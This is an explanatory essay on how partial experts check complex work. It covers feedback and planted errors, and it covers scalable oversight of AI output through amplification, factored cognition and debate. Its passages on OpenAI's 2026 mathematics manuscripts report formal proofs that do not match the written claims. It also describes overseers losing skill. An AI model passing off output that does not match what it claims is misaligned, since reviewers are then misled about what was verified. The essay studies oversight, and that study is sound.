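Learning a colleague's job takes time away from one's own. Suppose each of the three checkers makes a mistake on 5% of reports when fully specialised, and all three parts have to be right. The group then gets everything right 86% of the time. If each spends part of their training on a neighbouring field, their own error rate might rise to 8%. If a neighbour catches half of those mistakes, 4% remain, and the group gets everything right 88% of the time. The group breaks even if neighbours catch three in eight mistakes. This ignores false alarms, when the neighbour objects to something correct. So a little overlap can help a lot when it lets people recognise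 common mistakes, but it doesn't help when a colleague has to master the whole field to notice anything wrong.

Overlap has a second cost, because people who have read the same things may make the same mistakes. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, model this for agents that forecast events from partly shared evidence. Let ρ be the weight of the shared evidence in each agent's error, from 0 to 1. If shared and private evidence are equally noisy and all the sources are independent, the correlation between two agents' errors is

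ρ² / (ρ² + (1 − ρ)²).

This is 0.94 when ρ is 0.8, 0.5 when ρ is 0.5, and 0.06 when ρ is 0.2, so a low ρ gives more independent errors. But agents with nothing in common may not understand each other's reasons, so the paper concludes that some middle value is best. The formula supports the claim about errors but not the one about understanding, which it doesn't measure. In tests on 375 questions from a prediction market, agents with half of their evidence in common were right 77.9% of the time, 4 to 8 percentage points more often than the strongest rival methods. Giving every agent the same evidence removed most of the gain from discussion.

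### Relying on a report one cannot check

The cardiologist and the statistician can't repeat the chemist's analysis, and perhaps can't follow it. The philosopher John Hardwig argues in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that they can still rationally accept the result. If the cardiologist has good reasons to think that the chemist has good reasons for calling the compound pure, then the cardiologist has good reasons to believe it too, even without seeing or being able to understand the chemist's evidence. Hardwig's main example is a physics paper with 99 authors, on an experiment that none of them could have carried out alone. He concludes that either people can know things without personally having the evidence, or the knowledge in such cases belongs to the group.

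In a later paper, Hardwig said that an expert others rely on, such as the chemist, must be truthful, competent, careful and realistic about where their competence ends. The last requirement matters especially for partial experts, since a chemist may be excellent on purity and still overconfident about what an impurity does in the body. All four requirements concern the chemist's character and skill, which are hard for a cardiologist to judge. A cardiologist who can't assess the chemistry therefore needs some other kind of evidence that the chemist can be trusted.

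Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of such evidence in the 2001 paper that contains his earlier definition of an expert. He was considering a layperson faced with two experts who disagree, but a cardiologist reading the chemist's report is in much the same position.

| Evidence about the chemist | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| How well the chemist argues, and answers critics | Fluent people can be wrong, and the reader may not follow the argument |
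| Whether other chemists agree | They may have copied one another |
| What people who assess chemists think, including through degrees and posts | Credentials cover a whole field, not this particular question |
| Signs of interest or bias, such as payment by the manufacturer | An interest doesn't show that the report is wrong |
| The chemist's past record | Someone has to be able to tell when the chemist was right |

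On the first row, Goldman distinguishes following an argument from judging how someone performs in a debate. A cardiologist who can't assess the chemistry might still notice that one chemist answers every objection while the other keeps changing the subject. This is *indirect* evidence of who knows more, and it is weak because people can learn debating skills separately from chemistry. It gets weaker if the debaters know outsiders are judging them this way.

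Suppose one chemist has already called the compound pure, and a second one agrees. Goldman also explains that the strength of this new evidence depends on how much more likely the second chemist would be to agree if the compound were pure than if it were not. If the cardiologist is 80% confident of the purity before hearing from the second chemist, who checks independently and is right 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 9, and confidence rises to 97%. If the second chemist agrees with whatever the first one says, the ratio is 1 and confidence stays at 80%. Someone who copies half the time and checks properly the other half has a ratio of 0.95/0.55, or about 1.7, which raises confidence only to 87%. The cardiologist therefore needs to find out how the second chemist reached the verdict, and can do this without knowing any chemistry.

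Goldman thought an expert's past record might be the best of the five kinds of evidence. He argued that people who don't know chemistry can still judge some of a chemist's past statements, because some expert claims later become checkable by anybody. Few people can calculate when an eclipse will happen, but anyone can check the prediction on the day. If a chemist predicts that a compound will keep for two years in a warehouse, a non-chemist can read the test result two years later. Such records also supply the reliabilities that a weighted vote needs. Many claims never become checkable in this way. If the group rejects a drug, for example, nobody will find out what it would have done to patients.

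Susann Wagenknecht, a philosopher who observed how scientists collaborate, distinguishes two ways a scientist can depend on a colleague. Her dependence is *opaque* if she lacks the expertise to do the colleague's work or to assess it in any depth. It is *translucent* if she has that expertise but leaves the work to the colleague, for example to save time. In the interdisciplinary group that Wagenknecht studied, most cases fell between the two.

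The two kinds of dependence correspond closely to the two ways of being a partial expert. The cardiologist depends opaquely on the chemist because chemistry is outside the cardiologist's specialism. A second chemist who has read only a quarter of the manufacturing data depends translucently on the chemist who read the rest, because the second chemist has a limited view of the data but the expertise to judge it. Translucent dependence allows spot checks. If 5% of the first chemist's measurements are wrong, a colleague who repeats 20 chosen at random has a 64% chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.95²⁰). Knowing that a colleague could do this also gives the first chemist a reason to be careful. The cardiologist cannot make such a check, and must either rely on Goldman's indirect evidence or ask someone who depends on the chemist only translucently.

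Dependence on other experts can become less opaque as people work together. A cardiologist who works with chemists for years may never run an analysis but will learn which methods they distrust and how to recognize a vague answer. The sociologist Harry Collins calls this kind of fluency *interactional expertise*. It lets people ask good questions, but it doesn't replace the ability to do the work.

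### What the person who combines the reports must understand

The coordinator who combines the reports on the drug can't be an expert in all three fields, or the checkers wouldn't be needed. But the coordinator needs more than three verdicts of "pass", because verdicts alone would hide gaps between the fields, such as the difference between the batch the animals received and the factory's product.

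Some of these gaps are visible without specialist knowledge. If the chemist's report gives the batch number of the compound it describes, and the cardiologist's report gives the batch number of the compound the animals received, anyone can see that the numbers differ. The coordinator only has to know that nobody has established whether the difference is dangerous, and that the chemist and the cardiologist should discuss it. Every report should therefore state the material, dose and conditions its verdict applies to, even if the specialist thinks they are obvious, because the coordinator can't compare reports without them.

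The coordinator also needs the specialists' reasons. In the forecasting tests by Li, Tao and colleagues, most of the gain disappeared if agents did not share their reasons, even when they held different evidence. A coordinator who receives only a figure such as "95% safe" cannot tell whether it rests on a study that another report has already counted. With the reasons, the coordinator can see that the cardiologist and the statistician both relied on the same animal experiment, and can count it once.

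Other connections require knowledge of the fields, since comparing batch numbers would not suggest that an impurity might slow the drug's breakdown in the body. The coordinator also has to know the specialists' limits well enough to notice when one of them answers a question outside their field, such as when the chemist adds a reassuring line about side effects.

A coordinator who only summarises what the specialists have written will miss whatever they left out. In experiments by Li and colleagues, adding an agent that summarised each round helped one model a great deal and the other very little, while asking every agent for a reason against the leading option helped both. The coordinator of the drug report could ask each checker which fact from another field would change their verdict. The cardiologist might answer that a new impurity would, and the coordinator could then ask the chemist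 whether there is one.

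## Feedback and the substitutes for it

A coordinator can ask every checker the right questions and combine their reports sensibly without ever learning whether the verdict was right. *Outcome feedback* is information about whether the group's final answer was right. It differs from the mutual feedback on which Palermos and Tollefsen base group know-how, because mutual feedback need not reveal whether an answer is right. A group can use outcome feedback to train each member, learn whom to rely on, and detect a badly divided task. It may get enough feedback for one of these purposes and far too little for another.

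### Training the members

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying experts' mistakes, while Gary Klein, also a psychologist, studied their successes. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they asked when a professional's intuition deserves trust and, to their surprise, largely agreed. They give two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, signs that reliably accompany what is true or what will happen next. The person must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice and rapid, unequivocal feedback.

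Some nurses in intensive care for newborns can tell that a baby is developing a dangerous infection before the blood test comes back positive. They can learn to do this because the early signs are real and they soon find out whether the baby was ill. Long-range political forecasting lacks such reliable signs. In Philip Tetlock's research, highly educated experts forecast distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers did, which Kahneman and Klein attribute to the task rather than the experts.

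Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, but he did not wash his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease and made his record look excellent.

Most professionals are partial experts even within their own job, because they get feedback on some tasks and not others. Kahneman and Klein call this *fractionated expertise*. An auditor may be very good with accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud. Feeling confident is a poor guide to where the skill stops. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and he went on feeling that he understood each one even after statistics from the training school showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing.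 People seem to know their limits better in fields with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error. Structural engineers, for example, know when to consult a chemical engineer.

The three checkers of the drug report get very different feedback. The chemist can send a sample to the laboratory and learn within days whether a judgment about purity was right. The cardiologist may wait years to find out. Because nobody learns what a rejected drug would have done, the cardiologist mostly learns from experience to be stricter, and one who objected to every drug would never be corrected.

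Kahneman and Klein wrote about intuition, and a statistician who recalculates a starting dose line by line depends on it less. But the statistician probably still uses intuition to decide which lines look suspicious enough to recalculate.

### Finding out whom to rely on

In *Adaptive social networks promote the wisdom of crowds* (2020), Almaatouq, Noriega-Campero and colleagues tested whether groups can use feedback to shift influence towards their better-informed members. In two experiments with about 700 people each, groups of twelve estimated the correlation in scatter plots over twenty rounds. In each round all twelve plots had the same true correlation, but some people saw clear plots and others saw plots with outliers, a curved pattern or few points. Nobody knew how good their own plot was. After round ten the researchers reshuffled who got the clear plots.

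In the first experiment, some people worked alone. Others guessed alone, then saw the guesses of three fixed neighbours and could revise their own. A third group could choose up to three people to follow and change them after every round. Everyone saw how well all the participants had done. In the second experiment, everyone in a network could choose whom to follow, and the researchers varied the feedback by showing people no scores, only their own, or everybody's. They also looked separately at rounds 6–10 and 16–20, when the networks had had time to adapt.

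| Comparison | Cut in individuals' error, all rounds | Same, after adapting | Cut in group's error, all rounds | Same, after adapting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen neighbours instead of fixed ones | 17% | 36% | 18% | 40% |
| Own score instead of no scores | 7%* | 21% | 11%* | 29% |
| Everyone's scores instead of own score | 20% | 32% | 16% | 29% |

(The starred differences are small enough to be chance.)

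The networks improved partly because people chose to follow those who had done well. The correlation between a person's performance and their number of followers was 0.62 when everyone's scores were public, 0.3 when people saw only their own, and 0.2 when they saw none. People whose first guess was accurate also changed it less after seeing other guesses, so good information was not lost in the discussion. Once the networks had adapted, the plain average of all twelve members had 16% less error than the best person working alone with feedback, so the groups were not simply copying their best member.

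The experiment applies more to people whose expertise is partial because they have a limited view than to specialists, since anyone could do the task well with a clear plot. One score per person was enough to rank everybody. A specialist's reliability changes with the question, so a group of specialists would need a separate record for each subject. The participants also received a score after every round. In simulations, Almaatouq and colleagues found that as the scores became noisier, the networks' advantage over unconnected people shrank to nothing. They caution that even small changes in framing or incentives could alter such results.

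A handful of results is too few to rank people of similar skill. Suppose one chemist is wrong 5% of the time and another 10%. After each has judged twenty cases with known answers, there is a 61% chance that the better chemist has made fewer mistakes, a 21% chance that they are tied, and a 17% chance that the worse chemist has made fewer. If known answers arrive twice a year, it will take ten years to reach twenty cases.

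### Finding the faulty part

Learning that an output was wrong does not tell a group which part of it was wrong. Imagine a task with ten sub-tasks, each of which goes wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others, and assume that any one mistake spoils the output. All ten are right 0.95¹⁰ of the time, or about 60%, so about 40% of outputs fail. A wrong sub-task always means a failed output, so

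P(a given sub-task was wrong | the output failed) = 0.05 / (1 − 0.95¹⁰) ≈ 0.125.

After a known failure, each of the ten people still has an 87.5% chance of having done their part correctly. A manager who picks one of them at random to retrain will, seven times out of eight, choose someone who made no mistake.

If the same ten people always do the same ten parts, seeing more failures does not help the group identify a weak member. Suppose one member is wrong 20% of the time. The output then fails about 50% of the time whichever member it is, so no number of verdicts on the output can show who it is. The group can find out by swapping people between outputs, because outputs fail 50% of the time with the weak member and 40% with an ordinary replacement. By the usual statistical standard, though, an 80% chance of detecting that difference takes about 430 outputs with the weak member and 430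 without. Marking the two people's own answers gives the same chance with only about 75 answers from each.

Sometimes nobody is to blame, as when the impurity from the factory affected the heart and no sub-task covered it. Suppose the division into sub-tasks misses something like this in another 5% of outputs. After a failure, an auditor rechecks all ten sub-tasks and finds nothing wrong. If the auditor catches every mistake, the division must be at fault. If the auditor catches 80% of mistakes, the probability that the division is at fault is only about 35%, because the auditor had ten chances to miss an ordinary mistake. If the auditor catches 95%, the probability is 67%.

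A group that knows its members' error rates can also compare its expected failure rate with its actual one. If ten parts each err independently 5% of the time, they should spoil about 40% of outputs. If 55% fail, something else is going wrong. Correlated errors cannot explain the excess, because mistakes that occur together fall in the same outputs and so spoil fewer of them. The likely causes are a gap between the sub-tasks, a bad rule for combining the answers, or error rates measured on easier work. But the group can make this comparison only if it has an error rate for each sub-task, which it cannot get from final verdicts.

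### When the truth comes late or never

If nobody will know for ten years whether the drug was safe, the group has to make its own feedback. (Much of the assessment of AI safety is in the same position.)

One method is to plant errors. Some airport scanners project images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, which shows how many each screener catches. The coordinator of the drug report could likewise insert twenty mistakes into the text and remove them afterwards. If the checkers find sixteen, their catch rate is 80%. If they also find twelve real mistakes, the report probably contained 12/0.8, or fifteen, so about three remain. But twenty planted errors give only a rough estimate. The true catch rate could easily be anywhere from 58% to 92%, which would leave between one and about nine real mistakes.

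Planted errors train people as well as test them, because the coordinator can show each checker what they missed the same afternoon. They also solve the problem of blame, because the coordinator knows which sub-task contains each error. They can also test how the work is divided. If the coordinator changes the batch number in the cardiologist's copy, each part still looks fine by itself, and only somebody who compares the reports will notice. If nobody does, the group learns about the gap before any patient takes the drug.

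The method works only if planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If the checkers catch 80% of the planted errors but only 40% of the real ones, the twelve real errors they found leave eighteen undiscovered, rather than the three the method would estimate. Planted errors also can't include kinds of error that nobody has thought of.

Checkers may also be more alert when there is more to find. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looking for objects in cluttered pictures missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. A test full of planted errors will therefore make checkers look better than they are, unless the errors are planted during ordinary work, which also keeps the checkers alert.

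Another method is to have two people check the same thing separately. Suppose one chemist finds 20 errors in a section and a second finds 15, with 12 on both lists. The second chemist caught 12 of the first chemist's 20, or 60%. If the second chemist also caught 60% of all the errors, there are 25 in total. Together the two have found 23, so about two remain. The mathematician George Pólya published this estimate for proofreaders in 1976. It needs no known answers, but it assumes that an error one chemist missed is no harder than average for the other to find. If the section contains ten more errors that both chemists miss because a textbook they both used was wrong, the estimate stays at 25 even though 12 errors remain.

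Some questions are precise enough for a machine to check the answers. A program can recalculate the statistician's starting dose, but it cannot judge whether the animals' heart tracings look worrying. Mathematics allows far more mechanical checking than medicine, and a human panel and a machine both checked one famous proof.

### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 the astronomer Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid in which greengrocers stack oranges. That arrangement fills π/√18 of the space, or about 74%. In 1998 the American mathematician Thomas Hales, working with his student Samuel Ferguson, announced a proof. He had reduced the infinite number of possible arrangements to a few thousand cases and used a computer to rule out each one. The proof had about 300 pages of text and 3 gigabytes of programs and data.

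The *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, gave the proof to a panel of twelve referees led by Gábor Fejes Tóth, who worked on it for four years. In 2003 Fejes Tóth reported that the panel was "99% certain" the proof was correct, but could not certify all of the computer calculations. The editor, Robert MacPherson, told Hales that the referees would not be able to certify it later either, because they had run out of energy. The *Annals* published a shortened version in 2005, and the full proof appeared elsewhere a year later.

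The referees had a clear shared task, the right training and far more time than reviewers usually get, yet the proof was too long for them. The 99% figure was only a measure of how sure they felt. Checking whether such panels are right 99 times in 100 would require a record of many similar verdicts on proofs whose correctness was later settled, and no such record existed.

Hales responded by starting a project to rewrite the proof so that a computer could check every step. The project used proof assistants, programs that accept a step only if it follows from earlier ones by basic rules of logic. A small core of the program checks every step, so people have to trust only that core and not everyone who contributed. Hales expected the project to take about twenty years, but it took eleven. He and 21 colleagues published the result in 2017 as *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*.

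A proof assistant removes most of the trouble with long chains because it checks the last step as strictly as the first. It also lets partial experts work on separate pieces without understanding or trusting each other's work. Hales's team still had to join some pieces by hand. They classified the possible cases in one proof assistant and did most of the rest in another, so people had to confirm that the result carried between them meant the same thing in both.

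People also have to read the theorem itself to check that it matches what was meant, because a formal proof shows only that the formal statement is true. In 1831 Carl Friedrich Gauss proved Kepler's claim for arrangements in which the balls' centres form a regular lattice. If a careless definition of "arrangement" had allowed only lattices, the computer would have accepted a correct proof of Gauss's much easier theorem labelled as a proof of Kepler's.

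### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts, most of them produced by an unreleased model. They cover 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other fields, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a formal proof in Lean, a proof assistant. When OpenAI announced ten results earlier that year, however, it said that the model had formalised all of them, according to the announcement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

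Within a day OpenAI had withdrawn three of the manuscripts because of a single wrong sign, which invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the error, while Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* credits the company. OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts to fix proofs, hypotheses, statements and citations. In total, it withdrew or revised seventeen of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%. This is a lower limit on the share with errors, because it includes only manuscripts in which somebody noticed one.

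For the rest, press reports up to the end of November describe individual mathematicians reading individual papers, but none gives a count of manuscripts that outsiders have verified from beginning to end. OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about the release, but IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group has not endorsed the findings. According to Infobae, Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results without a Lean proof. One of the most prominent results, a special case of the Hodge conjecture, had still not been through review at the end of November. The number theorist Dongryul Kim, whose own work it simplifies, said he did not know whether anyone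 understood the proof, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a *Financial Times* report.

The way the manuscripts are written makes them slower to check. In Superinteressante's *Matematicalipse*, a mathematician at Monash University describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so hard to follow that he would have rejected it as a journal editor. Twelve referees ran out of energy checking one proof, even though they could question its author. Several hundred unformalised manuscripts need far more reading than that, so specialists will probably check the important ones first and leave many of the others unread.

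The release could still become a useful source of feedback. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that OpenAI records each correction as a new version and keeps the old ones public. Anyone can therefore study which kinds of mistake the model makes. If the company formalises more of the results, readers could also compare what human reviewers said about a proof with what Lean accepts. Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. The model attempted about 4,000 problems, and outsiders who see only the selected successes cannot work out how often its claims are wrong.

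Other OpenAI results show why people still have to check what a formal proof proves. In September the company released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion, along with a Lean proof. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, a mathematician could study the paper for months without learning why the verified result is true, and the verification would give no assurance about the paper's argument.

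The other dispute concerns Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a critical blog post, complains that reviewers mainly checked whether the Lean code agreed with the stated claims. OpenAI described one construction as completing the Standard Model of particle physics, but the post's author argues that it has nothing to do with that model, since it contains no Higgs field. If the author is right, checking the code against the stated claims would not have exposed the problem, because a physicist is needed to judge whether a formal object fits its name.

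### Losing the skill to check

All these substitutes need people who can still recognise a mistake, and that skill takes practice to keep. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that AI systems now do much of the work on which reviewers used to practise. A lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts, for instance, may become worse at noticing what a contract leaves out. The article does not measure any loss of skill. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) add in *Position* that a more accurate system does not remove the danger, because users of a system that seldom fails get few chances to learn from its failures. Passi and Singh (2026) likewise warn in *The Oversight Fallacy* that agents which nearly always work can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones.

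Lin and colleagues separate the loss of skill from *automation bias*, the tendency to accept what a machine recommends. The World Economic Forum mentions flight-simulator studies in which pilots made errors about 55% of the time when the automation was wrong and they had the information to catch the mistake. Those pilots may still have been able to fly without help, so researchers have to test people without the machine to find out whether they have lost a skill.

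Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) did roughly this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Four Polish clinics had begun using an AI system that highlights possible growths on the screen during bowel examinations. The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the nineteen doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

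The study was observational, so the AI system may not have caused the whole drop, or any of it. The patients in the two periods may have differed in ways that the researchers' statistical adjustments did not capture. The clinics also became much busier, going from 795 examinations to 1,382, including those with AI, and hurried doctors may find fewer adenomas. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it before it was introduced, which suggests that something besides lost skill had changed. The figures also don't show whether the doctors had become less able or had got used to looking less hard. Still, a drop of this size within three months among such experienced doctors is a good reason to test for the effect elsewhere.

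The World Economic Forum article recommends regular practice without AI, like the practice pilots get by flying with the autopilot off. The drug checkers could do the same by reviewing some reports unaided, with errors planted in them to measure how many they catch. But they would need about 290 planted errors before a fall in their catch rate from 80% to 70%, and another 290 after it, to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. A small panel would take a long time to review that many, so it could lose a good deal of its skill before the tests showed the loss.

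## How task-decomposed oversight of AI outputs works

The three checkers can't read everything an AI system writes, even if practice keeps their skills sharp. Since 2018, researchers have proposed several protocols that would let people judge such work in pieces. These protocols set rules for who asks, who answers and who judges, and AI systems do much of the dividing and answering. Most are meant for training as well as checking, because a developer who trains a system by rewarding its good answers needs a way to tell which answers are good.

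### Amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed *iterated amplification* for tasks that are too large for one person to do or to judge. They write H for a human expert and X for the AI system in training. H can put smaller questions to several copies of X instead of answering a hard question alone. Training repeats four steps:

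1. H receives a question and asks a subquestion that would help to answer it.
2. A copy of X answers the subquestion. H may ask more, up to a fixed number.
3. H combines the answers into an answer to the original question.
4. X learns to give that answer when someone asks it the original question directly.

To save H's time, a second model learns to imitate how H splits questions and combines answers, and it then produces the training examples.

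At first X answers at random, so H can answer only what H could answer alone. X learns those answers. H can then rely on X for simple questions and answer slightly harder ones, which X learns next. In one experiment, X was given a fixed way of shuffling 64 items and had to say where an item would end up after as many as 63 shuffles. Once X can handle two shuffles, H can work out the answer for four by asking X where the item lands after two, then asking where an item starting from that position lands after two more. The same method extends four shuffles to eight, and so on.

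On this and four similar puzzles, X learned almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. Training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples, while amplification needed only 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question. But a short program, not a person, supplied those demonstrations. Christiano and colleagues say their experiments do not show whether people can break down interesting real problems.

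For the drug report, amplification would start with small questions, such as whether one heart tracing shows a longer recharging time than another. Cardiologists can answer these, and X learns to do the same. A cardiologist can then work out whether the drug disturbs the heart at the proposed dose by splitting that question into smaller ones about tracings and doses and combining X's answers. X learns to answer this larger question too. Eventually the coordinator asks X about the heart, the chemistry and the statistics, and combines three short answers into a verdict. The original proposal has a single expert, but different specialists could split different questions. Nobody reads the whole report, although each person can open small parts of it when needed.

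The coordinator never sees the tracings, so cannot tell if X learned to read them badly. In the puzzles, X was always somewhat less accurate than the team it was imitating. The team, in turn, was slightly less accurate on harder questions than X was on easier ones, because the team needed several of X's answers to be right at once. These losses build up from level to level.

X also keeps none of the structure that produced its training examples. It answers the top question directly, perhaps by a method that nobody has examined. In that case, people have overseen the examples X learned from but not its reasoning about a new drug. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a later version that tries to reduce this problem by having the human, with the model's help, inspect the model whenever it changes.

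### The factored cognition hypothesis

Amplification can work only if several people or copies answering small questions can do better than one of them tackling the whole problem. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, built a research programme around this question. Its *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. You have fifteen minutes to answer a question about an unfamiliar branch of physics, which is too little time to learn the subject. But you can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself, who also have fifteen minutes each. The thought experiment then lets each copy call on 100 more.

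The added work grows about a hundredfold with each level of assistants, though nobody in the tree spends more than 15 minutes on the problem. One level adds 25 hours, two add about 2,500, and three add about 250,000, or roughly 140 working years.

The factored cognition hypothesis is that people who each see only a small part of a difficult problem can solve it together by breaking it into subquestions. More exactly, suppose that every worker is capable and well motivated, has fifteen minutes, and sees only one question, the answers to any subquestions they ask, and whatever parts of the source material they open. The hypothesis is that some way of organising such workers gives better and better answers to hard questions as their number grows, eventually matching what a capable person could achieve by studying the whole problem for as long as necessary. A weaker version is that such workers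 could reliably tell a good answer from a bad one, even if they could not have found the good one.

Ought tested this kind of checking on arguments about film reviews, and later replaced many of the human workers in its plans with language models. In September 2022 it published a software library and a tutorial for writing programs that combine many small calls to a model. It also built Elicit, a search engine that divides a literature review into subtasks, according to *AGISF Week 4*, a summary of part of a 2023 AI safety course.

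### Can hard thinking be divided?

Sceptics doubt that hard thinking can be split into fifteen-minute pieces done by different people. Someone halfway through a mathematics textbook can solve the next problem because months of exercises have changed how they see it. A relay of newcomers would have to pass on in writing everything those exercises taught, and much of it may be hard to put into words. Similarly, a toxicologist might notice something odd in the purity data on Monday and connect it with a heart tracing on Thursday. If two people had each seen only one of those facts, perhaps neither would have thought it worth reporting.

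Human organisations also give grounds for doubt. Companies divide problems among capable people who have far more than fifteen minutes each, and they still lose information between departments, duplicate work and settle for poor compromises. Adding staff to a confused project often makes it worse. A tree of strangers exchanging short messages should have even more trouble than organisations whose members can meet and talk.

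The course summary gives further reasons for doubt. Some tasks have steps that must be done in order. Sorting a list of n items, for example, takes at least log n sequential steps however many workers help. This is a mild restriction, because a million items need only about twenty such steps. The summary also cites the 1999 chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat "the World", a large group of amateurs advised by strong players. But the World chose its moves by voting, so the match is mostly evidence about pooling. Another reason is the author's guess that GPT-2, an early language model, could not match its successor GPT-3 even with the best methods for reasoning in steps. That seems likely, and it suggests that dividing a task only starts to help once each worker is good enough at its part.

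Christiano and colleagues reply that coordinating copies of an AI system should be easier than managing people. The copies can work one after another, so a task does not have to be suitable for parallel work. If training succeeds, they also have no rivalries or careers to protect. Dividing the task can be very inefficient, because the team only has to do slightly better than a single copy. If a team of ten copies does 10% better than one, the system can learn from the team, and the next team can be made of copies of the improved system.

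This last argument depends on how much X loses when it learns from the team. If the team performs 10% better than X in each round and X keeps the whole gain, 25 rounds multiply X's performance by nearly 11. But if X reaches only 90% of the team's performance each time, each round multiplies its performance by 1.1 × 0.9, or 0.99, and X slowly gets worse. A small gain from dividing the work is therefore enough only if X loses even less when it imitates the team.

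The course summary offers a second defence, arguing that division would still be useful for verifying an AI system's work even if it could not produce that work. Discovering a way to manufacture a drug may take an insight that nobody can schedule, but once the process is written down, chemists can check its steps separately. AI helpers can also supply far more steps than any human organisation could afford, as the million-move Towers of Hanoi experiment showed for a task with a known strategy. This defence is more convincing than the first, and oversight needs only verification. But judging whether a list of dangers is complete can take the same insight as drawing up the list, so checking divides well only when the finished work shows the checkers where to look.

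### Summarising books

In 2021, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI applied decomposition to a less tidy task by training a language model to summarise whole books. CeSIA's textbook chapter *Task Decomposition* describes the method. A fixed rule cuts the book into chunks, and people write summaries of some of them for the model to imitate. People then compare pairs of the model's summaries and pick the better one, and the model trains on their preferences. The model's summaries of neighbouring chunks then become the text for another round of summarising and human comparison. This repeats until one summary covers the book.

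People judging a summary near the top can read the summaries below it instead of the book, which makes the comparison quick enough to be practical. In this respect, the method is small-scale amplification with real human judgments. According to the course summary, most of the resulting summaries were good, but the method could miss a book's overall plot.

A remark in chapter 2 may matter only because of what happens in chapter 20, and someone who summarises only chapter 2 has no reason to keep it. If each summary keeps a seemingly trivial detail one time in five, the detail survives three levels of summarising less than 1% of the time. A batch number in the drug report is this kind of detail. The judge at the top would be reading summaries that had already dropped it, and would see nothing wrong.

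### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a protocol in which nobody has to work through the whole tree of questions. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave the most true, useful information. The systems are trained to win this zero-sum game.

If Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska, Bob can win the debate by proposing Bali, provided the judge prefers it. Alice can reply that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob can reply that a fast passport service takes two weeks. The full case for either place includes beaches, prices and weather, but the debate follows only the points the two sides still dispute. Irving and colleagues compare this with Go. Working out the best move means considering an enormous number of possible games, but an amateur can count the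 score after two experts play one game to the end.

Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below about a billion, and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After thirty splits they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. If Alice's total had been correct, Bob would have had no error to point out.

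Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, to show how much debate might expand the range of problems a judge can handle. Suppose the judge is a program that runs in a reasonable (polynomial) time. Alone, it can solve the problems in the class P. If one AI system supplies an answer with supporting evidence, the judge can check solutions to problems in NP, even though those solutions may be very hard to find. With two perfect debaters and enough rounds, it can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that need only a reasonable amount of memory but may need an astronomical amount of time. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, since real debaters are imperfect and human judges are not programs.

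The debate proposal assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", a claim about people and arguments that no theorem can establish. The original paper tested debate only on images of handwritten digits, with a simple classifier as the judge. When the classifier saw just six pixels, having debaters choose which ones to reveal raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The debaters could not fake pixels, and debates about documents need a similar guarantee that quotations are genuine.

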